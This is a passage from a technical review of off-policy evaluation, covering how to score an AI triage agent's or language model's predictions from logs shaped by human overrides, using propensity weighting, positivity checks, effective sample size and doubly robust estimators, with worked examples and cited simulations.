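|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Agent proposes closing | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Supervisor allows closing | 160 | 480 | 640 |
| Failures among closed cases | 96 | 48 | 144 |

Dividing the 144 failures by 0.8 gives 180, or a failure rate of 18% instead of 30%. If the log records the final actions, the evaluator might notice the error, because the weights add up to 800 instead of 1,000. If the log records the agent's proposals, all 800 of them count, including 160 cases that went to review and so provide no evidence about what happens after closing. The weights then add up to 1,000, so the total doesn't reveal the error.

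The 18% is the failure rate if the agent proposed closing every case and the supervisor kept intervening as usual. An organisation that plans to keep the supervisor may want this number, but it dangerously understates the risk for one that plans to remove the supervisor. Perfect predictions of what happens after closing would also get an OE ratio of 0.60, as if they greatly overestimated the risk.

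To score the policy of closing every case, the evaluator needs the probability that a case passes both steps. That is 0.8 times the probability that the supervisor approves, which depends on what the supervisor noticed. A human who can stop an agent therefore brings back the problem of private information, even if the agent's own probabilities were stored carefully. The problem also arises over time, as when an engineer watches an agent repair a server and stops it if something looks odd. The repairs that finish are then the ones that looked fine to the engineer.

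Editing also causes difficulty, because when a person half rewrites an agent's message, the result may not count as either following or overriding the advice. People who only supply information are less of a problem, because a user's answer to an agent's question becomes one of the agent's inputs and is reflected in the next stored probability.

Automated filters are easier to account for if they apply a fixed rule to logged information, because the evaluator can then reproduce their decisions. But if a filter always blocks certain cases, the logs will contain no closed cases of that kind to learn from.

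Agarwal and colleagues encountered overrides on the MSN homepage, where editors sometimes locked a story in place after the software had made its choice. Such systems often log only the editors' choice, alongside the probability of the software's choice. To measure the effect, the researchers overrode 10% of the actions in a training set, then used the faulty data to train a policy and estimate its performance. This estimate differed from the estimate on clean test data by a factor of 3. With correct records, the two estimates were always within 5% of each other.

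### Selective records and shortened text

Storage rules can bias a log even when every probability in it is right. To save space, an organisation might delete half the records of closed cases that went well but keep all the records of those that failed. In the triage log, the weighted records would then represent 300 failures and 350 successes, a failure rate of 46%. Deleting half of all records at random would only make the estimate less precise. If the organisation knows its deletion rule, the evaluator can correct for it by doubling the weight of each remaining success.

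Missing outcomes are harder to correct because people often decide which cases have their outcomes recorded. For example, Frauen and colleagues note that annotators may be less likely to rate difficult or lengthy material. Delays can also matter. If some actions' failures appear within minutes and others' take days, an early copy of the log makes the slower actions look safer. The Decision Service waits for a fixed period after every action before it releases the record.

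An evaluator can also create an unmeasured confounder by discarding information from a complete log. An alert's severity may appear only in its text, which an agent can read. Fitting a weight model to long text is difficult, so evaluators often reduce the text to a few features. If they keep only its length and category, the weights can't reflect severity, and the estimate for the triage log falls back to 17.8%.

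Jin and Syrgkanis provide some evidence of how much information can be lost in such a step. They trained models to predict the ratings of news summaries and used them to pick the best language model for each article. When the predictions came from text features and a small randomised sample, the picks' shortfall from the ideal was on average 9% larger than that of the best method in each setting. With a compressed representation of the text and the same kind of sample, it was 78% larger. They tested predicted ratings, not weights, but a weight model can't use information that the compression removed either.

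### A simulation of recommender logs

Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, simulated two million recommendations to test what happens when the evaluator has to estimate the probabilities. The simulation has two items and two groups of users. One item succeeds with 70% of users in either group. The other is a niche item that always succeeds with one group and never with the other. The logging policy sees each user's group and usually recommends the item that suits them. The evaluator sees only which item was recommended and whether it succeeded.

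If the groups are equally large and the policy picks the better item for a user 90% of the time, nine in ten of the users who received the niche item belong to the group that likes it. Its recorded success rate is therefore 90%, but the rate would be 50% if everyone received it. An evaluator who estimates the propensities from how often each item appears would choose the niche item over the one that succeeds with 70% of users. With these group sizes, the evaluator keeps making the wrong choice until the logging policy errs at least 30% of the time, because the policy's skill causes the confounding. Weighting by the true probabilities identified the item that is better overall, and more data would not have corrected the estimate based on item frequencies.

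The standard checks didn't reveal the problem. One compares the propensities with how often each action occurs, and it passes automatically because the evaluator calculated the propensities from those frequencies. Another checks whether the average weight is 1. Jeunen and London prove that it will be for any target policy. For the policy of always taking action $a$, the proof is one line:

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}(A=a)}{\hat\pi(a)}\right] = \frac{P(A=a)}{P(A=a)} = 1.$$

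These checks can't show why the agent acted, but they are still worth running because they can catch a log that pairs a probability with the wrong action. In the supervisor example, the weights that added up to 800 revealed this error.

The simulation is deliberately simple and gives the evaluator no information about users. A real log would usually contain some, which might reduce the error. But Jeunen and London cite published work that assumes the propensities don't depend on the user or context, so this extreme case is not purely hypothetical.

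### A health coach with reconstructed probabilities

Ozolcer and Bae (2025), in *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, applied weighting to the log of a deployed language-model agent. The agent discussed users' health data with them and could run code, search the web or send email. Seven students talked with it over several days and rated 280 of its 350 responses.

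The researchers wanted to know how the agent would have performed if it had always used a tool, never used one, or followed one of two other rules. The log didn't record the probabilities of the agent's choices, so they trained classifiers to estimate them. One classifier predicted which tool the agent would use, if any, and the other predicted whether its answer would be concise or detailed. Their inputs included features of the conversation, recent tool results, and survey measures of the user's health literacy and confidence.

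Always using a tool scored highest overall, at 0.304, compared with 0.044 for never using one. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198, overlap heavily. The estimates also suggested that constant tool use would harm users with low health literacy and high confidence. With seven people spread over four such groups, one or two of them could produce such a result.

Ozolcer and Bae acknowledge that the sample is small and narrow and that reconstructed probabilities can bias the results. The estimated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of about 16 percentage points for tool use and 5 for answer style. They evaluated each turn separately and don't claim an unbiased estimate for whole conversations. Based on the method's diagnostics, they still consider it stable enough to guide further development.

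That conclusion relies too much on the diagnostics. As in the triage log with hidden severity, an estimate can be wrong even when the propensities match the observed frequencies perfectly. The agent chose its tools after reading the user's words, but the classifiers used only features of those words. A difficult question could make the agent run code and also make the user harder to please. Responses with a tool got lower ratings, 4.02 on average compared with 4.38, and the study can't be used to determine how much of the gap came from the questions. The study also estimated how well the agent would perform, which is a different task from scoring its predictions.

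### Direct evidence is thin

Frauen and colleagues argue that query difficulty, user groups and routing confound the logs of language-model agents, but they present the solution mostly as a research agenda. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much hidden inputs distort the score of a deployed agent's predictions.

Some newer methods don't use propensities. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) assumes that the log may come from an unknown mixture of model configurations. It trains a model of the environment on the log and simulates how a new agent would perform in it. The mixture doesn't introduce confounding if chance decided which configuration handled each case, but if someone assigned configurations according to a difficulty that the log doesn't show, the simulated environment will have the same confounding as the log.

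Jin and Syrgkanis used real summaries by 20 language models but simulated the users' choices between them. They measured regret, which is how far the chosen model's score fell below the best model's on a scale from 0 to 1. Regret was 0.0128 with 2,000 confounded records and 0.0123 with 20,000, so ten times as much data barely reduced it. Learning from only 20 randomised ratings gave a higher regret of 0.0170, while 200 gave 0.0121. The confounding did little damage in this setup, but the researchers chose how strong it was, and an organisation can't assume that confounding from its own users or routers would do as little.

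An organisation that stores its agents' probabilities could measure the error that fitted propensities introduce by scoring the same predictions twice, once with the stored probabilities and once with propensities fitted to the logged inputs. A gap too large to be due to chance would mean that the log lacks something important or that the weight model has the wrong form. If the two scores agreed, the organisation would have some reason to trust fitted propensities for records of the same agent that predate the stored probabilities.

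## Positivity and actions the log rarely contains

An evaluator can't score an action that nobody took, even if the log records probabilities perfectly. Such gaps in the log violate the positivity assumption. A violation is structural if the action was impossible for some cases, perhaps because company rules forbid closing an alert about a payroll server without review. It is practical if the action was possible but so rare that the log contains few or no examples of it. Collecting more records eventually fixes a practical violation but not a structural one.

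Suppose a rule in the triage example had forbidden operators to close severe cases. The log would contain 540 closed mild cases with a weight of 1.11 each, and 54 of them would have failed. The weights would add up to 600 instead of 1,000, which is a useful warning sign. But many analysts divide by the sum of the weights, which gives 60 failures out of 600, or 10%. That is the failure rate for mild cases only, whereas 30% of all cases would fail if operators closed everything. Leaving severity out of the weight model would replace the positivity violation with unmeasured confounding, which is harder to notice because the weights would then add up to 1,000. Every case would have a propensity of 0.54, and the estimate would still be 10%.

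Now suppose operators close 1% of severe cases. About 4 of the 400 stay in the analysis, each with a weight of 100. The estimate is still correct on average over many logs, but its standard deviation is about 15 percentage points, compared with 3 in the original example. In about one log in eleven, the closed severe cases include no failures and the estimate is around 6%. The usual 95% confidence interval then runs from about 4% to 8%, because its width depends on the failures in the log.

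Evaluators often summarise this loss of precision with the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted records that would give about the same precision:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size is 441 for the original triage log and 25 when operators close 1% of severe cases. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, shows that in a large log the effective sample size, as a share of all records, approaches $1/\mathrm{E}[1/\pi]$, the harmonic mean of the propensities $\pi$ for the target policy's action. A few very small propensities can pull this mean close to zero.

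A value of exactly zero has no such effect. When the rule forbids closing severe cases, the effective sample size is 540, higher than in the original log. The missing cases have no weights, so they don't enter the formula.

### How trust removes the evidence

Complete compliance is ideal for scoring the policy "always follow the recommendation", because no record is censored, but the same log cannot be used to score any other policy. Suppose the system recommends closing all 600 mild cases, and the organisation wants to know how they would fare under review. If operators follow the advice in 90% of these cases, 60 go to review and each gets a weight of 10. At 99% compliance there are 6 reviewed cases, each with a weight of 100, and at 100% there are none. As staff come to trust the system and follow it more often, the organisation gradually loses its ability to check whether the advice is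 better than the alternative.

Replacing the system raises the same difficulty. Suppose a new version recommends review for 100 cases that the old version would close. If operators always followed the old version's advice, the log contains no outcomes under review for those cases. The two versions agree on every other case, so only the missing outcomes could show which version is better.

The log also has gaps when operators distrust the system enough to always send a certain kind of alert to review, because it then has no evidence about what happens when those alerts are closed instead. Operators are most likely to do this with alerts that look dangerous, so evidence may be missing for the cases where mistakes would do the most harm.

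A learned agent that always picks its top choice has propensities of 0 or 1. Li points out that weighting is then unidentified, so even an unlimited log could not determine the answer. A deterministic target policy is less of a problem, because positivity only requires that the logged decision maker sometimes took the target's actions.

Li tested what determines this overlap in a benchmark of rules that treat a fixed share of people, such as the fifth of customers most likely to respond to an offer. The logging was synthetic, and Li kept every propensity at 0.02 or above, so no weight could exceed 50. Making the logging policy more or less decisive barely changed the median effective sample size, which stayed between 52% and 56% of the log. When Li also made the logging policy differ more from the target policy in whom it treated, the median fell from 56% to 42% and then 19%. With the most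 decisive logging, simple weighted estimates failed in 8% of settings when the two policies were most closely aligned and in 32% when they were least aligned. Operators can therefore behave predictably and still produce a useful log, but they need to have taken the actions that the evaluator wants to score.

### Long episodes

Small departures from the policy add up when a case involves many decisions. Suppose operators follow an agent's advice with probability 0.9 at each decision, and the log contains 1,000 episodes:

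| Decisions per episode | Episodes that follow the policy throughout | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 349 | 2.87 |
| 20 | 122 | 8.23 |
| 50 | 5 | 194 |

If an episode has a 0.9 probability of following the policy at each decision, its probability of following it through all 50 decisions is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$. In a log of 1,000 episodes, about five would remain uncensored. If 30% of episodes would fail at the end under the policy, each failure among those five adds 19 percentage points to the estimated failure rate after weighting. In about a fifth of such logs, none of the remaining episodes fails and the estimate is zero. The organisation would need about 19,400 episodes to have 100 that follow the policy to the end.

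Only decisions where the operator could depart from the policy count towards the weight. If the agent takes 50 steps but the operator can intervene at only ten of them, the weight is 2.87.

Keogh and van Geloven created a similar shortage in scenarios 4a and 4b of their simulations by making treatment much more common. In the additive hazards design, the chance that an untreated patient with a health marker of 10 would start treatment at a visit rose from 27% to 68% in scenario 4a and to 56% in scenario 4b. Few of the 3,000 patients were still untreated after the last visit. These are the average errors in the weighted scores for "never treat":

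| Scenario | Design | Untreated patients left | OE ratio | c-index | AUC | Scaled Brier score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | Additive hazards | 31 | −0.007 | −0.002 | +0.054 | +3.4 |
| | Proportional hazards | 25 | −0.026 | 0.000 | +0.034 | +3.6 |
| 4b | Additive hazards | 73 | −0.003 | −0.001 | +0.021 | +1.2 |
| | Proportional hazards | 73 | −0.009 | −0.001 | +0.007 | +0.7 |

The weight model had the correct form throughout, so the errors come from the shortage of records. These errors make the prediction model look better than it is. In the additive design, the prediction model's true scaled Brier score was about 1.2%, but the average estimate in scenario 4a was about 4.6%.

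The variation between runs is worse than the average error. The published standard errors imply that the gap between the estimated and true scaled Brier scores had a standard deviation of about 12 points in scenario 4a and 5 in scenario 4b, compared with 1 when treatment was less common. An evaluator with a single log could easily score a weak model as excellent or worthless.

The OE ratio and the c-index were much less affected, probably because they also use events from the early visits, when many patients were still untreated. The AUC and the Brier score at the time horizon depend heavily on the few patients who reached the end untreated and without an event. For "always treat", the errors were negligible because most patients now started treatment early. A log that is adequate for scoring predictions under one policy can therefore be nearly useless for another.

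### When the action is a whole text

A language model writes a reply as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the whole reply is the action, its probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities, so reweighting one model's replies to represent another's is a severe form of the long-episode problem.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested whether such reweighting can work. They had five model configurations answer the same 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models. The replies of Llama 3.3 70B served as the log. The other four configurations were the same setup with a different random seed, the same model with a changed system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and one that gave deliberately confusing answers. GPT-5 graded every reply, so they could check their estimates of each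 configuration's average grade. The weighted estimates used the logged replies and a cheaper model's scores, calibrated on a sample of GPT-5's grades.

The raw weights were extremely uneven. Landesberg and Narayan stabilised them by smoothing, so that a reply's weight depended on its score from the cheaper model, and by mixing several versions to reduce the variance. The effective sample sizes, as a share of the log, improved enormously:

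| Target configuration | Raw effective sample size | Stabilised | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Changed system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Confusing answers | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The stabilised estimates still ranked configurations slightly worse than chance, putting 47% of pairs in the right order when averaged over different amounts of data. Scoring fresh replies from each configuration with the calibrated cheaper model ordered 94% of pairs correctly.

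Effective sample size measures how equal the weights are, and an analyst can make weights more equal without adding information. In the triage log, giving all 640 followed cases the same weight raises the effective sample size from 441 to 640 and moves the estimate from the correct 30% to 17.8%. Giving every logged reply a weight of 1 maximises the effective sample size, but the estimate for every target is then the logged model's average grade. The stabilising procedure could mix in constant weights like these.

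Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a bound based on coverage. Let $T$ be the set of replies that are typical of the target model. A share $\alpha$ of the target's replies falls in $T$, but only a share $\beta$ of the logged ones does. Correct weights have to raise that share from $\beta$ to $\alpha$, so the logged replies in $T$ must have an average weight of $\alpha/\beta$. Squaring this and multiplying by the share $\beta$ shows that those replies contribute at least $\alpha^2/\beta$ to the average squared weight. The standard error of a weighted average over $n$ records is then at least

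$$\frac{\sigma_T\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the smallest amount of random variation in the outcomes of replies in $T$, and $\chi^2$ measures how uneven the correct weights are within $T$. Landesberg and Narayan chose $T$ so that $\alpha = 0.9$. The last column of the table is their estimate of $\beta$.

For the larger model, $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is 2.1, about twice what it would be if $\beta$ were also 0.9. Landesberg and Narayan report a total penalty of 24 for this model and 61 for the changed prompt, so most of the penalty must come from the unevenness within $T$. The changed prompt has a much larger penalty than the larger model despite its better coverage, so good coverage is not enough to trust a weighted estimate, although low coverage is a reason to distrust one.

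Unreliable recomputed token probabilities may also have caused part of the failure, since the identical copy should have had a raw effective sample size of 100%. Landesberg and Narayan acknowledge that they can't separate the two causes. In their simulation with exact probabilities, coverage still fell from over 80% for 25-token texts to under 1% for 400-token texts when the models differed moderately or strongly, so better probabilities alone would not fix the method for long texts.

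Landesberg and Narayan prefer to generate fresh replies, which works because a grader can read a new reply. This doesn't help with an alert that went to review, since nobody can generate what would have happened if the operator had closed it. But they expect weighting to remain usable for short outputs and for choices between tools, and an operator's choice to follow or override is closer to those cases.

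### Targets built from the logged model

Overlap is easier to achieve when the target policy only selects among the logged model's own outputs. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes $N$ replies to a prompt and a scoring program keeps the best one. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, show how to evaluate this policy from a log with one ordinary reply per prompt.

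If no two replies have the same score and each reply is rare, a reply's weight is approximately $N F^{N-1}$, where $F$ is the share of the model's replies to that prompt that score lower than it. An evaluator can estimate $F$ by drawing more replies, without knowing any token probabilities. The weight can't exceed $N$, however long the reply is.

The effective sample size is still small when $N$ is large. Under the same approximation, it is a fraction $(2N-1)/N^2$ of the log, which is 44% for $N=4$, 12% for $N=16$ and 3% for $N=64$. Schweisthal and colleagues also warn that large $N$ favours replies that are rare in the log. They add a model of the outcome to reduce noise and propose choosing $N$ using a conservative lower estimate of the improvement.

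*OTROPE* replaces likelihood ratios with optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. It represents each reply's meaning as a list of numbers, then chooses weights that bring the old model's labelled replies as close as possible to a sample of the new model's replies. It uses the weighted replies to correct an automatic grader's errors. In a toy example with a large difference between the models, nearly all the likelihood ratios were close to zero, so the ordinary correction almost vanished. Optimal transport gave the smallest average error.

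This method needs less overlap because it assumes that the grader makes similar errors on replies with similar meanings. That assumption is plausible for grading essays but risky for computer commands, where changing one character can turn a harmless action into a destructive one. The method also needs real outcomes for actions similar to the target's. If operators never closed severe alerts, the closest available records would be closed mild ones, and matching to those would produce the 10% estimate again.

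### Checking the overlap

Landesberg and Narayan suggest requiring an effective sample size of at least 30% of the log and coverage of at least 70%, among other checks. They set these thresholds for about 5,000 records and differences of about 0.02 between policies. Only the identical copy reached the coverage threshold in their experiment.

Li found that effective sample size was good at ranking logging environments by risk, but weak at ranking different target policies on the same log. The best cut-off also varied between datasets. When propensities were estimated, its AUC for identifying the failing settings fell from 0.85 to chance level. With a poor propensity model it fell to 0.05, so the failing settings nearly always looked safer than the sound ones. This can happen in the triage log, where a weight model that omits severity makes all the weights equal, giving the worst estimate the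 highest effective sample size.

Plain counts are more informative than an effective sample size. For each kind of case and each decision, the evaluator should list how many cases arrived and how many received the target's action. If 400 severe cases arrived and none were closed, the counts reveal a gap that an effective sample size of 540 hides. The evaluator should also report the share of the total weight that belongs to the few records with the largest weights. Counts become harder to interpret as the number of logged variables grows, because almost every combination of their values is rare. The evaluator then has to group cases by what is likely to affect the outcome, and can still miss a gap within a group.

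### What each remedy changes

Truncation, also called clipping, puts an upper limit on the weights. In the log where operators close 1% of severe cases, a limit of 10 reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from about 15 points to 3. But the four severe cases then count as 40 instead of 400, so the estimate describes a population in which 6% of cases are severe instead of 40%, and the estimated failure rate falls to about 13%. Lower limits bring the estimate closer to the one from the unweighted subset approach. An evaluator who truncates should report the score under several limits, because a score that moves steadily as the limit rises depends on records whose weights truncation reduces.

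Restricting the population is more transparent. The evaluator can report a failure rate of 10% for mild cases and state that the log can't support a figure for severe ones. The restriction must use information from before the decision, and readers must be able to tell which cases it covers. Overlap weights have a similar but more gradual effect, weighting each followed case by its probability of an override. In the original triage log, this gives a failure rate of 39%, because the cases that operators treated least predictably get the most weight. No organisation receives that mixture of cases, so the figure is hard to use.

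Changing the policy being evaluated can keep every case in the analysis. If operators always reviewed severe cases, the log fully supports the policy "close mild cases and review severe ones". An organisation wary of automation may want to evaluate this policy anyway. But the score under this policy gives no information about the system's predictions for closing severe cases.

Looser policies also retain more records. Keogh and van Geloven advise evaluators to study only strategies that enough people in the data followed, and suggest that pragmatic definitions can help. One such definition includes a grace period. For example, "take the server offline within 24 hours" fits far more records than "take it offline immediately". In the example with 50 decisions, allowing up to five overrides raises the number of matching episodes from 5 to 616 out of 1,000. But the operators choose which recommendations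 to reject. If they reject the dangerous ones, the score describes the system with its worst advice removed, and an organisation would be wrong to use it as evidence for full automation.

A small shift from current behaviour is another option. Suppose the target policy is that operators override half as often, so that they follow each recommendation with probability 0.95 instead of 0.9. Following multiplies a record's weight by $0.95/0.9 \approx 1.06$, and overriding multiplies it by $0.05/0.1 = 0.5$. No record leaves the analysis. The average squared weight after 50 decisions is

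$$\left(\frac{0.95^2}{0.9} + \frac{0.05^2}{0.1}\right)^{50} \approx 3.9,$$

so the effective sample size is about 254, compared with 5 for following every recommendation. The result answers a question about a modest change, in which chance decides which overrides disappear among cases that look alike in the log. It also suits average outcomes better than predictions. A forecast of what happens if the operator follows all the advice is not a forecast for a policy that still includes overrides, so the evaluator would need new predictions for the mixed policy.

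Outcome models keep the original question and rely on an assumption where the log has no data. Suppose alerts have severity grades from 1 to 5, and operators close only grades 1 to 3, with failure rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. A straight line fits these rates closely and predicts 34% for grade 5. A curve that doubles at each grade fits them exactly and predicts 80%. The log can't show which prediction is right, and a confidence interval calculated from either model would leave out the uncertainty about which model to use.

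Doubly robust methods combine an outcome model with weights, but they can't avoid this extrapolation. Where the log has no relevant records, there is nothing to weight, and the estimate comes from the outcome model alone. In Landesberg and Narayan's language-model experiment, the best doubly robust method ranked 94.1% of pairs correctly, compared with 94.4% for calibrated scores of fresh replies without weights, so the weighted log added no useful information. An organisation that needs an answer about actions its operators never take has to justify the outcome model on other grounds or add some randomness to future decisions.

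## Getting the weight model right

A weight model describes how operators decide, so it should use the information they had at the time. With a deployed AI system, this includes the facts of the case, what has already happened in it, the recommendation, and the predicted risk on the screen. The displayed risk belongs in the model even if the log contains every input that determines it, because operators react to the number they see, and a simple regression on the inputs can't reproduce the output of a complicated system. Boyer and colleagues include the predicted risk in the propensity when they derive the calibration curve.

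Keogh and van Geloven made a similar choice in their liver transplant study. Their prediction models used four blood measurements separately, while their weight models used the MELD-Na score, which combines the four and was used to rank patients under American allocation rules. The weight models also included the time since the start of follow-up and allowed continuous variables to have nonlinear effects. When a system advises on a case repeatedly, the evaluator should likewise update the inputs at every decision. If the organisation redesigns the screen partway through the log, the weight model may also need separate terms for the two periods.

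### Wrong forms and missing variables

Suppose the triage system recommends closing 1,200 cases and predicts the risk of failure correctly for each one. The screen shows any risk above 50% in red. Operators follow the advice in 90% of ordinary cases but only 25% of red ones. The evaluator fits a logistic regression, which assumes that the log-odds of following change in a straight line as the displayed risk rises:

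| Displayed risk | Cases | Followed | Failures among followed | True follow rate | Fitted follow rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 360 | 36 | 90% | 96% |
| 40% | 400 | 360 | 144 | 90% | 77% |
| 70% | 400 | 100 | 70 | 25% | 31% |

The regression fits a sudden jump as a slope. With the fitted rates, the estimated failure rate under "close every case" is 37.3% instead of 40%, and the perfect predictions get an OE ratio of 0.93.

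The evaluator can fix this error from the log by counting how often operators followed the advice at each displayed risk. A model with one rate for ordinary cases and another for red ones gives exactly 40%. A more flexible model can't fix the estimate when the log lacks severity, as in the earlier example where the estimate stayed at 17.8% instead of 30%.

In scenarios 6a to 6d of their simulations, Keogh and van Geloven gave the weight model the right variable in the wrong form. These are the average errors for "never treat":

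| Scenario | Mistake in the weight model | OE ratio, additive | OE ratio, proportional | Scaled Brier (points), additive | Scaled Brier (points), proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | Logarithm of the marker (plus 20) instead of the marker | −0.002 | −0.009 | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| 6b | Square of the marker instead of the marker | −0.012 | −0.152 | +4.19 | +1.21 |
| 6c | Squared term left out | −0.014 | −0.088 | +0.03 | −0.41 |
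| 6d | Wrong link function | +0.001 | +0.008 | +0.30 | +0.64 |

A link function converts the model's linear score into a probability. The researchers replaced the usual logistic curve with one that approaches 0 and 1 more slowly, and this did little harm. Using the logarithm of the marker also did little harm, because the logarithm is close to a straight line over the marker's range.

Squaring the marker caused much larger errors in the proportional hazards design, where the marker is centred near zero. Patients with a marker of 2 had a 50% chance of starting treatment at a visit, and those with a marker of −2 had a 12% chance. The two values have the same square, so the model gave both groups the same probability. The resulting error of −0.152 is about as large as the −0.149 from ignoring the marker altogether. In the additive design the marker averages about 10 and is rarely negative, so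 its square still ranks patients almost correctly. The OE ratio was nearly right there, and an evaluator who checked only that ratio would have missed the problem, but the scaled Brier score was about 5.4% instead of 1.2%.

### Combining two models

An evaluator can also estimate the score without weights, by modelling the prediction error directly. Let $h(L)$ be the average squared error among followed cases with logged variables $L$, and let $\hat h$ be an estimate of it. The conditional loss estimator averages $\hat h$ over every case in the log, including the overridden ones:

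$$\hat\psi_{\text{CL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat h(L_i).$$

For a yes-or-no outcome, the evaluator needs to model only the failure probability $m(L)$ among followed cases, because expanding the squared error gives $h = p^2 + m(1-2p)$.

The weighting estimator needs a model of the propensity instead:

$$\hat\psi_{\text{IPW}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\mathbf{1}(A_i=a)}{\hat\pi(L_i)}\,(Y_i-p_i)^2.$$

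Boyer and colleagues suggest weighting when the evaluator knows more about how people chose actions, or when the outcome is very rare, and the conditional loss when the process behind the outcomes is better understood. The doubly robust estimator uses both models. It starts from the modelled error and adds a weighted correction for the amount by which that model was wrong on the followed cases:

$$\hat\psi_{\text{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left[\hat h(L_i) + \frac{\mathbf{1}(A_i=a)}{\hat\pi(L_i)}\Big\{(Y_i-p_i)^2-\hat h(L_i)\Big\}\right].$$

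For any fixed pair of fitted models, its average error is

$$\mathrm{E}\left[\big(h(L)-\hat h(L)\big)\left(\frac{\pi(L)}{\hat\pi(L)}-1\right)\right].$$

The first factor is zero if the model of the prediction error is right, and the second is zero if the weight model is right, so only one of the two models needs to be right.

The same formula works for failure rates, with $Y$ in place of the squared error. In the original triage log, suppose the outcome model wrongly gives every case a 17.8% risk, while the propensities are right. The outcome model then predicts 178 failures per 1,000 cases. Among the 100 closed severe cases, it predicts 17.8 failures when there were 60, and dividing the gap by the propensity of 0.25 adds 169. Among the closed mild cases, it predicts 96.2 when there were 54, and dividing that gap by the propensity of 0.9 subtracts 47. The corrected total is 178 + 169 − 47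 = 300, which is the true number of failures.

The combination also helps when both models are slightly wrong. Suppose the outcome model estimates the severe risk at 50% instead of 60%, and the weight model estimates the severe propensity at 0.30 instead of 0.25. Used alone, either model would give a failure rate 4 percentage points too low. The doubly robust estimate is only 0.7 points too low, because its error depends on the product of the two models' errors. For the same reason, evaluators can use flexible machine learning models, even though these approach the truth more slowly than a simple regression of the correct form.

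None of this protects against hidden confounders. If the log doesn't record severity, an outcome model that gives every closed case a 17.8% risk is correct for the logged data, and so is a propensity model that gives 0.64. The doubly robust estimate is still 17.8%, because neither model accounts for how the overridden cases differ.

Boyer and colleagues derive the estimator for a fixed action and leave policies that depend on the case to later work. An evaluator can handle such a policy for a single decision by treating "followed the advice" as the action. Keogh and van Geloven call doubly robust versions of their method a priority. With repeated decisions, such versions would have to model how each case develops over time, which is much harder than modelling one outcome.

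### A simulation with the wrong models

Boyer and colleagues' second experiment tested what happens when one of the models is wrong. They simulated three predictors and a treatment that about 55% of people received, and scored a prediction model under the policy of no treatment. The correct weight and outcome models both contained a squared term, and the wrong versions left it out. The prediction model itself had the wrong form throughout. Its true Brier score was 0.211, and these are the average errors in the estimates over 10,000 repetitions:

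| Estimator | Both models right | Weight model wrong | Outcome model wrong | Flexible models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional loss | 0.2% | 0.2% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| Weighting | 0.2% | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Doubly robust | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Using all the observed outcomes without correction gave an error of −2.1%, which was smaller than the error from weighting with the wrong model. For the AUC, however, weighting with the wrong model reduced the error from −5.4% to −2.8%. The flexible models could fit the data without an explicit squared term. Boyer and colleagues report that every estimator was biased when both models were wrong.

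The weighted Brier score also varied about 30% less between runs with the wrong weight model than with the right one, so an evaluator who chose the model with the more stable score would have chosen the wrong one. The protection that the doubly robust estimator provides can also reduce precision. When the outcome model was wrong, the estimator was still correct on average but varied more than any other in the table.

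### Three answers from one statin study

The study of cardiovascular risk without statins gave different answers depending on the estimator. These are the estimated errors of the two prediction models, with standard errors in brackets:

| Estimator | Ordinary model | Model built for the no-statin policy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional loss | 0.086 (0.005) | 0.085 (0.004) |
| Weighting | 0.109 (0.013) | 0.099 (0.009) |
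| Doubly robust | 0.090 (0.006) | 0.087 (0.005) |

If the weight model and the outcome model were both right, the three estimators would differ only by chance. Boyer and colleagues describe the differences as two to three standard errors and conclude that at least one model may be wrong. The evidence is only suggestive, since the gap between 0.086 and 0.109 is less than twice the standard error of the weighted estimate. Both models were simple regressions without curves or interactions, so either could plausibly have the wrong form.

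The disagreement also weakens the case for the model built for the no-statin policy. Its advantage was 0.010 with weighting, but only 0.003 with the doubly robust estimator and 0.001 with the conditional loss. It did better by all three measures, but an organisation would have little reason to replace a working system for a gain of 0.001.

### Probabilities recomputed after the event

When a language model makes the decisions, an evaluator may try to avoid fitting a weight model by using the language model to recompute the probability of its logged action. The evaluator feeds the finished text back into the language model and reads off the probability of each token, a procedure called teacher forcing. However, the recomputed probability can differ from the one the model used when it sampled the action.

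Researchers know the problem from reinforcement learning, where one program usually generates a model's answers and another computes the updates to the model. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two programs assign different probabilities to the same token even when they load identical parameters. *Beyond Precision* (2026) points out that computers round numbers, so the order of addition affects the result. The effect is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many specialised parts. A tiny rounding difference can change which parts the model uses, and this affects the later layers too.

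Most of these differences in token probability are small, but a few are very large. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the average difference is small but the largest can reach 1.0, which means that one program assigns a token a probability of nearly 1 while the other assigns it nearly 0.

Yu and colleagues show which tokens suffer most. Let $q$ be the probability at sampling, $p$ the recomputed one, and $\varepsilon$ the difference between their log-odds. Then

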